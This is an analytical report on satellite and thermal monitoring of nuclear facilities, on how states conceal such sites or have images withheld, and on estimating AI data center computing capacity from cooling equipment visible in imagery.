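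The project did better in April 2021. Beyond Parallel judged from that spring's thermal images that the reprocessing plant was active and the reactors were not. The IAEA reported the same that August.

### The 38 North readings of 2016 and 2017

38 North had tried the method earlier, with similar results. Its *Checks and Balances*, which covers January 2015 to August 2016, found much more heat at the reprocessing plant in March 2016 than in March 2015 and took this as support for reports of a reprocessing campaign. Comparing the same month in both years removed most of the seasonal effect.

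At the 5 MWe reactor, the analysts saw no significant change and thought it was off or running at very low power. In June 2016, Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, listed reprocessing and renewed activity at the reactor among the signs seen at Yongbyon. The thermal images had apparently detected the reprocessing but missed the reactor activity. They also showed strong heat at the reprocessing plant that August, after reprocessing had probably ended. 38 North suggested that the building might still be cooling down, but summer sunshine is a simpler explanation.

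38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* describes heat at the reprocessing plant in September and October 2016 and again from March to June 2017, and infers at least two previously unreported reprocessing campaigns. In Beyond Parallel's later images, the same plant was nearly always warm in those months, with or without smoke from the steam plant. The first warm spell was much shorter than the five months that the IAEA in 2021 considered enough to reprocess a full reactor core. North Korea could have reprocessed a smaller amount of fuel, but the thermal images are weak evidence that it reprocessed any.

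The dates in this report are also inconsistent. It excludes images from November 2016 because of cloud, yet describes a drop in heat at the enrichment plant that month.

38 North's thermal images showed unusual heat over the experimental light water reactor (ELWR) in December 2016 and January 2017. The heat almost certainly did not come from a running reactor, because the IAEA's 2024 report says the ELWR's commissioning began in October 2023. 38 North had judged at the time that the ELWR was unlikely to be running. It suggested that the wind might have carried warm air from the 5 MWe reactor next door, or that workers might have been heating pipes to stop them freezing. It also warned that it was pushing Landsat data "to its limits."

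### How the IAEA words its conclusions

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009, and its reports separate what it sees from what it infers. In the 2024 report, the agency "observed" water leaving the ELWR but wrote of "indications" that the 5 MWe reactor and the centrifuge plant were operating. It called the steam plant's activity in 2023 "consistent with" waste treatment or maintenance. The agency cautions that all these judgments are limited by its lack of access, without which it cannot confirm whether a facility is operating, how it is designed or what it is for.

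The agency uses firmer wording when it has better physical evidence. For example, it concluded from warm water at the ELWR's outlet that the reactor had reached criticality. The 2024 report cites no roof temperatures for either reactor.

The IAEA can also change how it describes a site when new evidence emerges. In 2024 it said the Kangson complex "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. Its latest full report, dated 28 August 2026, calls Kangson an enrichment facility. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* adds that the agency saw signs that an annex at Kangson had begun operating in January.

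The same report identifies a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. North Korean state media had published photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit to a centrifuge hall in June. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports that the IAEA first called the hall's layout "consistent with" the new building. By August the agency had matched the photographs to satellite images taken during construction and identified the building as the plant.

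The IAEA estimated that the building could hold up to 28 centrifuge cascades of the type in the photographs. But it could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contained, how well they performed or how much they were running, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026). Kurs' *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* reports that the agency therefore did not estimate the plant's output. VERTIC, a research organization that studies treaty verification, calculated that North Korea's known enrichment plants together could produce about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. The IAEA was unwilling to make the assumptions about the centrifuges on which that figure depends.

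Grossi is sometimes less guarded in speech than the agency is in its written reports. The Express Tribune quotes him telling reporters in Seoul in April 2026 that the agency had "been able to confirm" a rapid increase in operations at the Yongbyon reactor. The agency had no more access then than when it wrote that it could not confirm such things, so the written reports are the better guide to how certain it is. His statement of 18 November was careful again. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) quotes him describing the latest extension to Yongbyon's older centrifuge plant as "externally complete," which does not indicate whether any centrifuges are inside.

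## How sites are kept from view: roofs, insulation, burial and withheld images

North Korea left the outside of its new centrifuge extension in plain view, so Grossi could at least say that it was finished. Other governments have tried to hide even that much by putting roofs over bombed buildings, disguising a reactor as an old fort, digging plants into mountains and working between satellite passes. Governments that license satellite companies can also keep images from the public, so outside analysts can lose sight of a place even when nothing there has been altered.

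Pabian writes that such measures are as old as aerial reconnaissance and rarely succeed completely. That is probably true of large plants, but the record is biased because it omits sites that stayed hidden. Iraq gives a rough idea of how much can stay hidden. The US Air Force's survey of the 1991 Gulf War found that planners had two Iraqi nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began. Inspectors later found more than twenty sites.

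### The roofs at Natanz and Isfahan

For several months after the attacks of June 2025, Iran did very little at the nuclear sites the United States had bombed. In *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, Rodgers found almost no sign of repair in images from that autumn. Nobody had replaced the transformers and generators at Natanz, and at Isfahan debris still blocked access to many of the damaged buildings.

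In December 2025, Iran began building a roof over the remains of the Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant, the main above-ground enrichment building at Natanz, and finished it by the end of the month. It completed a similar roof over a damaged building in the northeast corner of the Isfahan site in early January 2026, and did not explain either one. CBS News' *Satellite photos show activity at Iran nuclear sites as tensions rise* (2026) describes the roofs as the first major activity visible by satellite at any of the bombed nuclear sites since the June war.

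A new roof over a ruined building blocks the view from above, and a metal roof also blocks radar. Analysts can no longer see workers clearing the rubble or what they remove. They can still see trucks and cranes arriving, earth piling up outside, and any repairs to the power supply. A thermal sensor can measure the roof's temperature, but this would reveal very little if the ruin is unheated.

Three analysts told reporters that they did not think Iran was rebuilding. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research organization, thought Iran wanted to find out whether assets such as small stocks of highly enriched uranium had survived, and to recover them without being seen. Sarah Burkhard of the Institute for Science and International Security also expected a salvage operation. Sean O'Connor of Janes thought the roofs were there to hide work rather than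 to make the buildings usable again.

The condition of Natanz supports them, since its electrical system still appeared to be destroyed and centrifuges cannot run without power. But all three looked at the same few images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

The rubble of an enrichment plant contains toxic and mildly radioactive uranium compounds, so a crew clearing it would want a roof to keep off the wind and rain even if concealment did not matter. Iran could have wanted both shelter and concealment, and photographs of a roof cannot distinguish between the two purposes. Analysts had even less evidence at Isfahan, because the function of the covered building is not public. Israel had said only that its strikes there hit places connected with making centrifuges.

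Iran also covered a structure that winter at Parchin, a military site southeast of Tehran. *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026) reports the Institute for Science and International Security's finding that Iran had built a cylindrical chamber at an explosives-testing site there and covered it with concrete. The analysts presumably knew the chamber's shape from satellite images taken before the concrete went on. Covering a structure hides later changes to it, but analysts can still use the earlier images.

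### A reactor made to look like a fort

Syria hid its reactor near Deir ez-Zour, also known as al-Kibar, from the start of construction. According to Pabian, the builders chose a remote place where the terrain blocked the view from the ground. They put much of the reactor below ground level and built a false façade around the rest so that it looked like the Byzantine forts along that stretch of the Euphrates. They also buried the utilities and avoided conspicuous fences and guard posts.

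The reactor had no cooling tower either, because it was to use river water. Together, these choices removed most of the features an interpreter would look for at a reactor, namely the tower, the power lines, the security and the familiar outline of the hall. A large square building remained, along with a pumping station on the riverbank that had no obvious user. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, apparently before it had started, so analysts could not check for warm water at the outlet.

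American analysts had noticed the reactor building in satellite images but could not work out what it was for. In 2007 Israel passed on photographs taken at ground level and indoors during construction, reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer. They showed the reactor vessel and the outer walls before the façade went up. The United States published some of them in April 2008, which let the public see the building's resemblance to the 5 MWe reactor at Yongbyon.

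Once analysts had the photographs, they could match the building to its satellite images and trace its construction through older images in the archive. By then Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building on the site. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

The disguise therefore worked against satellites until a stolen set of photographs revealed what the building was. A big windowless building in a desert valley is odd, but many odd buildings are not reactors, and an analyst cannot raise an alarm about every one. Once somebody knew this one was a reactor, its remaining features were easy to interpret.

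Other countries concentrated on hiding the power supply, since heavy electrical equipment is one of the better clues to an enrichment plant. Iraq enriched uranium with electromagnets, which use a lot of power. Pabian reports that Iraq put one such plant in a large grove of date palms at Tarmiya and ran the high-voltage lines underground for about the last 1.5 kilometers. At Natanz, Iran buried the utility connections and enclosed the substation in a building that looked like a workshop. It also put the only vehicle entrance to the underground halls inside what looked like a plain warehouse.

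South Africa relied more on the setting, making and assembling its bombs in a building inside a test track for military vehicles, where fences and secrecy would be expected. In all of these cases outsiders could photograph the site but had no reason to think it was nuclear. A better camera would have given them one only if it had captured equipment the builders had forgotten to hide.

### The cold reactor building at Yongbyon

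Renovation may also make a building harder to monitor, even if nobody planned it that way. Workers refurbished the 5 MWe reactor building in 2025, and since then it has looked cold in Landsat's thermal images. Daily NK reports that on 21 December the building measured −5 to −6 °C, while the river beside it measured 0 to −1 °C. Chung, who took the readings, thinks North Korea fitted thermal cladding to the roof and walls. In an earlier Daily NK article, he describes it as insulation made of urethane foam and similar materials.

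The river is a poor comparison in freezing weather. The rest of the area measured between −2 and −7 °C that day, so the building was well within the normal range. A month later it was more unusual, at 3 to 4 °C below the area's average of −11 °C. Before the work, in April 2025, it had been 3 to 4 °C above average, so the change to explain is about 7 °C relative to the area's average.

The table compares the effects of insulation, brighter paint and lower emissivity. The estimates use the same illustrative values as before, with an indoor temperature of 20 °C, outdoor air at −10 °C, and a roof whose heat loss falls from 60 to 9 watts per square meter. They also assume that a clear January morning brings about 400 watts of sunlight per square meter, of which the new paint reflects 30 percent more than the old rusty surface did. Where wind matters, the lower figure is for a brisk wind and the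 higher for calm air. The last column assumes that the building fills a quarter of its 100-meter Landsat pixel.

| Possible cause | How much colder the roof looks | How much colder the pixel looks |
|---|---|---|
| Better insulation | 1.7 to 4.6 °C | 0.4 to 1.2 °C |
| Brighter paint | 4 to 11 °C | 1 to 2.7 °C |
| Emissivity 5 percent lower | About 3 °C | About 0.8 °C |

On these figures, paint matters more than twice as much as insulation. In calm air, all three effects together would lower the pixel's temperature by less than 5 °C. For the roof alone to account for the 7 °C drop, it would have to look 28 °C colder than before. Some of the drop must have come from the ground and buildings around the reactor, or from comparing April with January, because a dark roof warms far more under the April sun than in midwinter.

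A January image of the old roof would be a fairer baseline, and Beyond Parallel's study comes close to providing one. It found only weak heat over the reactors in January 2022 and January 2024, and none in February 2023, although a reactor was running each time and nobody had refurbished the building. The cold reading of January 2026 therefore has precedents. The cold December reading is more unusual, because the same study found strong heat in December of both 2022 and 2023. Something about the building or its surroundings probably changed, but the temperatures are not enough to establish that cladding was the cause.

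Ordinary repair would explain much of this. 38 North reports that by July 2025 workers had cleaned years of rust and dirt off the building's roof and walls. The wider renovation of Yongbyon, which began in 2022, had largely left out this reactor. 38 North's later article says that workers resealed or replaced the roof, painted the walls and did similar work on nearby buildings. Neither article reports visible insulation. Chung inferred it from the temperatures, and he leaves open whether its purpose was to save heat or to hinder satellites.

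If North Korea meant to conceal the reactor's operation by reducing heat loss through the roof, the method was ineffective. Assuming a roof area of 2,500 square meters, cutting heat loss by 51 watts per square meter would hold back about 130 kilowatts. The reactor produces some 20 megawatts, roughly 150 times as much, and nearly all of that leaves in the cooling water. Analysts could still tell from the warm outflow that the reactor was running.

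The new surface still deprives analysts of whatever the roof could add to the evidence from the river. That loss would matter if the outlet were out of sight or under cloud-cooled winter ice that gave an ambiguous reading. Analysts also can't treat readings from before and after the summer of 2025 as one series, since the same heat indoors would now produce a different temperature outside.

### Plants inside mountains

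The Soviet Union buried more of its nuclear program than any other country is known to have. At Krasnoyarsk-26, now Zheleznogorsk, it built three plutonium-production reactors and a reprocessing plant inside a mountain beside the Yenisei River. The rock protected them from attack and hid the buildings that photo interpreters would have compared with Hanford. The railway running into the hillside, the power lines, the excavated rock and a new town for the workforce remained visible, and the CIA had identified the complex by 1965.

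Heat was of limited help there because the Yenisei carries roughly 3,000 cubic meters of water a second. A reactor of 1,900 MWt, the size of the two at Seversk, would warm the fully mixed river by only about 0.15 °C, so an analyst would have to detect the warm water close to the outlet.

China began an underground plutonium complex of its own but never finished it, and Pabian reports evidence that it planned another. It also put most of its second generation of nuclear plants in or around the Sichuan basin, where low cloud usually covers the ground. Jinkouhe, the diffusion plant whose start American analysts misjudged by about five years, is in Sichuan province. Cloud gives much less protection against today's radar satellites.

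Iran has used two kinds of underground construction. At Natanz, workers built the main halls in an open pit, then covered them with concrete and earth. Commercial images from 2002 showed the halls before they were covered, so outsiders knew their size and layout even after they were hidden. The cover story was that the project was for combating the spread of deserts. At Fordow, Iran tunneled sideways into a mountain, so there was never an open pit to photograph. The site was on a military reservation, which suggested an ordinary military purpose. The United States, Britain and France exposed the plant in September 2009, days after Iran had told the IAEA about it.

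Tunneling leaves a heap of broken rock, or spoil, that an analyst can measure, but the heap indicates only the total volume of digging. If Habib's 500-square-meter centrifuge plant had a ceiling 6 meters high, excavating it would produce 3,000 cubic meters of rock. An access tunnel 300 meters long, 5 meters wide and 5 meters high would produce another 7,500. Less than a third of the spoil would come from the hall, and a 420-meter tunnel of the same width and height, with no hall, would produce the same amount.

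A buried plant also needs electricity and a way to shed heat, though a centrifuge plant can run on little power and give off little heat. The 200 kilowatts from Habib's plant would warm a few square meters around a vent. Landsat could not detect that, but one of the new satellites with 3.5-meter thermal pixels might if the analyst already knew which hillside to examine.

A fire in July 2020, probably sabotage, damaged a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz. The head of Iran's nuclear program then announced a larger replacement "in the heart of the mountain," and digging began that year at Pickaxe Mountain, about a mile south of Natanz. Rodgers compared images of the site from 30 June and 30 September 2025. By the second date, Iran had finished a security wall around the whole site and extended one portal on the eastern side and one on the western side, and was covering both portals with gravel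 and sand. An earth bank stood in front of the single southern portal, which suggests that Iran was not using it.

Rodgers offers three explanations: Iran may be building the assembly hall it announced, moving in other work such as the uranium metallurgy it lost at Isfahan, or preparing a secret enrichment plant. The images fit all three about equally, because each would need tunnels, portals and a wall. The public announcement favors the first, though Iran could have changed its plans after the bombing. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2025 that satellite images could not settle what was happening at the site and that inspectors should come and look, but his government was keeping them out.

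Burial also makes bomb damage very hard to judge, even for the country that dropped the bombs. BBC's *Satellite images reveal new signs of damage at Iranian nuclear sites* describes damage to access routes and tunnels at Fordow and near the tunnel entrances at Isfahan in June 2025. At the time, a leaked American intelligence document was casting doubt on the overall effect of the strikes. Photographs could show a cratered road or a blocked entrance, but not the centrifuges, which were out of sight both before and after the attack.

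### The filled tunnels at Isfahan

Iran has also closed tunnels with earth. By late January 2026 it had packed two of the entrances near Isfahan with dirt, and CBS News reports that it had done the same before the June war. Workers had cleared a third entrance and built new walls beside it. Less than three weeks later, Delrue reported that all three were buried and that Iran had fortified two entrances at Pickaxe Mountain. The IAEA's report of 27 February mentions regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels, some of which may have been for filling them.

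Filling a tunnel entrance with earth protects it against missiles and raiding parties. The earth also blocks analysts' view into the entrance, though they could see very little there anyway. But it makes it easier to detect material being removed. A satellite that passes once a day will usually miss a truck that stops briefly at an open tunnel. If Iran had to dig for two days before it could bring anything out, the satellite would pass twice during the work, and later images would show disturbed soil and tracks.

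An entrance that stays full of earth from one image to the next is fairly good evidence that nothing large has gone through it. This applies only to entrances that analysts know about, and only if they get images often enough to notice someone digging the earth out and putting it back.

### India's preparations in 1998

States can use timing to hide activity at a site, though not the buildings themselves. The usual example is India's nuclear tests of May 1998, partly because the United States had detected the same kind of preparations two and a half years earlier.

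In late 1995, American satellites photographed work at the Pokhran test site in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador talked Indian officials out of a test by showing them some of the evidence, but they also learned from it which signs had given the work away.

In 1998, according to later Indian accounts, army engineers did much of the work at night and left the site looking undisturbed by morning. India exploded three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May. The US government learned of the first tests from India's announcement.

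David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA, gave India credit for its concealment but put much of the blame on the American side. American officials had assumed that the new Indian government would weigh the drawbacks of testing as they would, although the governing party had campaigned on a promise to make India a nuclear power. He also found that the agencies had more images than their analysts could examine properly. Officials told reporters at the time that a satellite had recorded signs of preparation in the hours before the first test, when no one was on alert to look at the pictures.

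The case resembles China's 1964 test, which analysts did not expect before the end of the year even though they had seen the tower at Lop Nur. In India's case, concealment made the signs fainter, and an assumption about politics then made them seem unimportant. It is hard to know how much each contributed. If analysts had been more suspicious, they might have asked for more images and examined them sooner, and working at night might not have been enough to hide the preparations.

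Only work that can be stopped and restarted can be hidden by timing it between satellite passes. A test site can stand idle all day, but a production reactor has to run for weeks and an excavation keeps getting deeper. Pabian quotes a 2006 recommendation in a Chinese military journal, prompted by alarm over Google Earth, that important activities take account of the intervals between passes. Those intervals have shortened as the number of satellites has grown. Planet Labs now has more than two hundred satellites and photographs most of the world's land once a day. Daily photographs alone would not have revealed the work at Pokhran, because one taken in the morning would have shown the site looking normal. Radar and thermal images taken at night would have had a better chance.

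### How the United States can restrict commercial images

Outside analysts depend on someone being willing to sell them images. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, every commercial satellite operator based in the United States has needed a government license since 1992. The license allows the government to order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. Because the order goes to a satellite operator and not to a publisher, it largely avoids the constitutional protection of the press.

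The US government has never formally used its power to restrict commercial satellite images. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 2020, the government revised the rules to limit any restriction to the smallest area and shortest time necessary, and acknowledged that an American restriction achieves little if foreign companies sell similar images.

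A 1996 law, the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, forbids American agencies to license images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. For about two decades regulators applied this as a limit of 2 meters per pixel, even after foreign companies had begun selling images with half-meter pixels. In 2020 they lowered the limit to 0.4 meters, so a car could cover about 50 pixels instead of about two.

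The 2-meter limit on image resolution made the Dimona reactor harder for the public to study than most reactors of its size. The dry air added to the difficulty by leaving little vapor over its cooling tower. Buildings and large earthworks were visible at 2 meters, but fans, pipes and vehicles mostly were not. In February 2021, a few months after the limit was eased, the Associated Press published a Planet image that showed a deep new excavation beside the reactor. Israel did not say what it was for.

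### The restrictions of 2026

Planet went much further during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 6 March the company imposed a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the delay did not cover Iran. Five days later Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and, as Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions* describes, widened it to all of Iran and the allied bases nearby. Planet said it wanted to keep Iran from using the images to choose targets.

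On 4 April the delay became an indefinite hold on images taken since 9 March. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that the American government had asked all satellite companies to do this, and that Planet would release images case by case when the need was urgent or in the public interest. The request was formally voluntary. Vantor, formerly Maxar, said nobody in the government had contacted it. It was already applying its own controls, which can limit who buys existing images and who may request new ones.

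A delay of four days, or even 14, does very little harm to nuclear monitoring. A reactor runs for weeks, and a new roof will still be there when the picture arrives. The delay might give Iran time to move material before outsiders noticed, but they could still establish afterward that it had. An indefinite hold does more harm because nobody can say when the evidence will become available. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, argued that two weeks was enough to stop Iran from using the pictures to choose targets. He suspected that the longer hold had more to do with embarrassing images.

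His argument about targeting is persuasive for fixed objects that Iran could not already see, and for troops and aircraft that move. His account of motive, which he offered as a guess, is less persuasive. The government's case also had a gap, because CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran had other sources, including a satellite acquired from a Chinese firm.

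Planet's indefinite hold lasted about three months. In early July the company restored access to the images it had collected since 9 March (SatNews, *Breaking Orbital Silence*, 2026). Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) puts the release at about 250,000 images and reports that BBC News used them to examine damage around Isfahan and Bushehr.

The wider restrictions have eased but not disappeared. Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, posted on 6 October, reported that the zones where the image reseller could not deliver high-resolution images had shrunk significantly in the preceding weeks. In late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* opinion article, still described Planet's access to the region as only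 partly restored. Both accounts of Planet can be true if it opened the archive in July but kept limits on some places or customers.

### Who filled the gap

Other suppliers filled part of the gap almost at once. Journalists bought high-resolution pictures from Airbus in France, typically for a few hundred dollars each, and from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. They also used free images from the European Union's Copernicus satellites. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, used Copernicus radar to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. The best optical images from Copernicus have 10-meter pixels, which are small enough to show a new roof or a large patch of fresh earth at a tunnel, but too large to count the trucks beside it.

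Militarnyi quotes Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, as saying that Chinese companies also offered images of the same places. He doubted that the American restrictions on images worked, since Iran could get them elsewhere while journalists and aid organizations often could not. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with images.

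The most unusual supplier of images was Iran, whose state-affiliated media published satellite pictures of the damage Iranian attacks had done to American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the *Washington Post* located 128 of these pictures and checked 109 against Copernicus images. The newspaper counted damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites. In older Planet images, its reporters also found ten damaged structures that were not in Iran's pictures.

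A belligerent can give a slanted account with genuine pictures by choosing which ones to publish. Iran had good reason to show burning radars in Kuwait and Bahrain, but it has no reason to publish a picture of what is under the roof at Natanz. Its images therefore could not replace Planet's for anyone studying Iran's own nuclear sites.

European suppliers may not be a permanent alternative either. Kelevitch writes that since July the European Union has also been delaying images of the Gulf of Oman after an American diplomatic request. The US House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. The American government is these companies' largest customer, so they often do what it asks without being required to.

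The IAEA seems to have kept some access to images of Iran during Planet's hold, since in June, while the hold was still in force, it reported no further movement at Isfahan or Natanz. The agency has not publicly identified the images it used. It may have bought them from Airbus or another foreign company, or received them under Planet's exception for urgent needs.

Evidence withheld under a restriction can be recovered later only if the satellite took the picture. Planet's satellites photograph the land routinely, so when the company opened its archive, analysts could look back for the day somebody cleared a tunnel or moved a truck. The satellites that take the sharpest images mostly photograph what customers order. If Vantor declined an order for Isfahan in April and nobody else placed one, there is no picture from that month to release.

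## Measuring a data center's activity from above

Withheld images are less of a problem for studying AI data centers in the United States, because few owners try to hide the sites. Companies announce many of them, local governments publish the permits, and anyone can buy pictures of the construction. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, combines these sources to estimate each site's computing capacity.

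Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and run chips specialized for AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors or Google's TPUs. Its directory covers 96 such data centers. Their computing equipment could draw a total of 15.1 gigawatts, and cooling and other overheads would bring that to 19.6 gigawatts. The largest, which Amazon built at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment.

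Nearly all of this electricity leaves as heat. As a chip switches tiny currents on and off, the resistance of its circuits turns their energy into heat. The results leave through fiber-optic cables as pulses of light, which carry almost no energy. The power that runs the fans and pumps ends up as heat too. A site that draws 100 megawatts therefore has to shed about 100 megawatts of heat continuously, or its chips will overheat within minutes.

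Water or air carries the heat from the chips to equipment that is usually outdoors. Some sites have wet cooling towers, which evaporate water as a reactor's towers do. Others have air-cooled chillers or condensers, whose fans blow outside air over coils of hot refrigerant.

### From fans to computing capacity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate computing capacity from photographs. They first find a location, usually from news reports, company statements or social media. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

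To identify a data center, analysts look for three features together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse may be just as large, but a building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably not a data center, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

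Next, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans, ideally in images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, they have worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. Two formulas turn the total capacity into power:

IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead

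Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole facility's power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

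One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives the towers a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. That is 0.63 megawatts per square meter of fan opening, within the 0.4 to 0.7 range for the power-station tower that the Savannah River team studied. The cooling overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2. If it were 1.1, a value chosen for illustration, the building would have about 191 megawatts of IT power and 230 megawatts of facility power.

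The last step is to estimate the number of chips. If nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. It divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak performance.

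The result depends heavily on the type of chip. The table compares two Nvidia chips, assuming in each case that the Omaha building's 191 megawatts power only chips of that type and their overhead. The calculations use Nvidia's published specifications and Epoch AI's overhead figures.

| Chip | Power for each chip and its share of equipment | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, announced 2022 | 1,450 W | 132,000 | 132,000 |
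| B200, announced 2024 | 2,090 W | 91,000 | 231,000 |

Google uses its own chips at Omaha. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, which would give this building about 160,000. It also projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site's power will grow by two-thirds and its computing capacity about 4.5-fold, so an analyst who counted only fans would miss most of the growth in computing capacity.

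### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. For the Omaha building, this gives a range of 105 to 421 megawatts. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an earlier version of the method that attributed this uncertainty to fan speed, which a photograph does not show.

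The errors Epoch AI has found so far are smaller. In the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases it could only compare the model's estimates with another figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

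These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI found larger errors and then adjusted the model to fit the reference figures. A better test would use sites left out of the tuning.

The close match at Omaha is also limited evidence for the model, because nobody measured the heat leaving the building. A permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which Epoch AI uses an industry rule to convert to about 212 megawatts of heat, within 1 percent of the model's estimate. The rule assumes that the towers cool the water by 10 °F (5.6 °C). If they cooled it by 15 °F, the same flow would remove 318 megawatts. The match is still useful because it shows that the model can estimate a tower's nominal rating from its fans.

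Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a larger error than misjudging the fan speed. Epoch AI's researchers applied their formula for wet cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Dry equipment needs at least three times as much air as a wet tower to remove the same heat, so the fans could shed 500 megawatts at most. Albright and Brannan apparently made a similar mistake at Khushab, where they took a reactor's shield for its vessel.

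Amazon's standard data centers are harder still because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

Epoch AI therefore looks for other evidence. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, it had six sources for the power capacity of each building. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Even a correct capacity figure does not show how much power is in use, which Epoch AI says typically averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

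According to 404 Media, the sites the directory listed in November 2025 held about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the directory covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate both the capacity at the listed sites and the world total. The directory mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and has more American sites than foreign ones. It also misses many data centers below 100 megawatts, which together may make up a large share of the total.

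### Ajman and the unfinished steel

Photographs are particularly good at showing whether construction is on schedule. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organization, compared a series of images with the announcements of Khazna, an Emirati company building a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman. (The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's directory.)

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free image taken the day before by the European Sentinel-2 satellite confirms this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from November shows that the line was the start of a paved road.

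On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. In an image from 3 April, however, builders had not finished laying the foundations, and much of the eastern side was bare ground. That image was taken 18 days before the announcement, so it does not disprove the claim on its own. But images from late May and June show workers still covering the foundation with what look like concrete slabs, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. If Khazna meant the frame of the building, the claim was at least four months early, though it may have meant something else by "steel structures."

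Khazna had also promised in October 2024 that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April it said the first phase would be completed in December 2026, which fits the images much better. By mid-November 2025, the roof was well advanced.

An analyst could have detected the delay with a few free or inexpensive images, because a missing wall is easy to see. Finished data centers change much less. The study found that vehicles at an operating site show that staff are probably there, but little else.

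### Turbines in Memphis

The study's other case was Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. An image from October 2025 shows three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 and 150 megawatts. The third was about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the author inferred that it could supply roughly the same amount, and the utility's plans confirmed this. The inference was possible because there was a substation of known capacity next door for comparison.

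The cooling equipment was less informative. Colossus has both wet towers and air-cooled chillers, and Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure of 300 megawatts falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence for the method.

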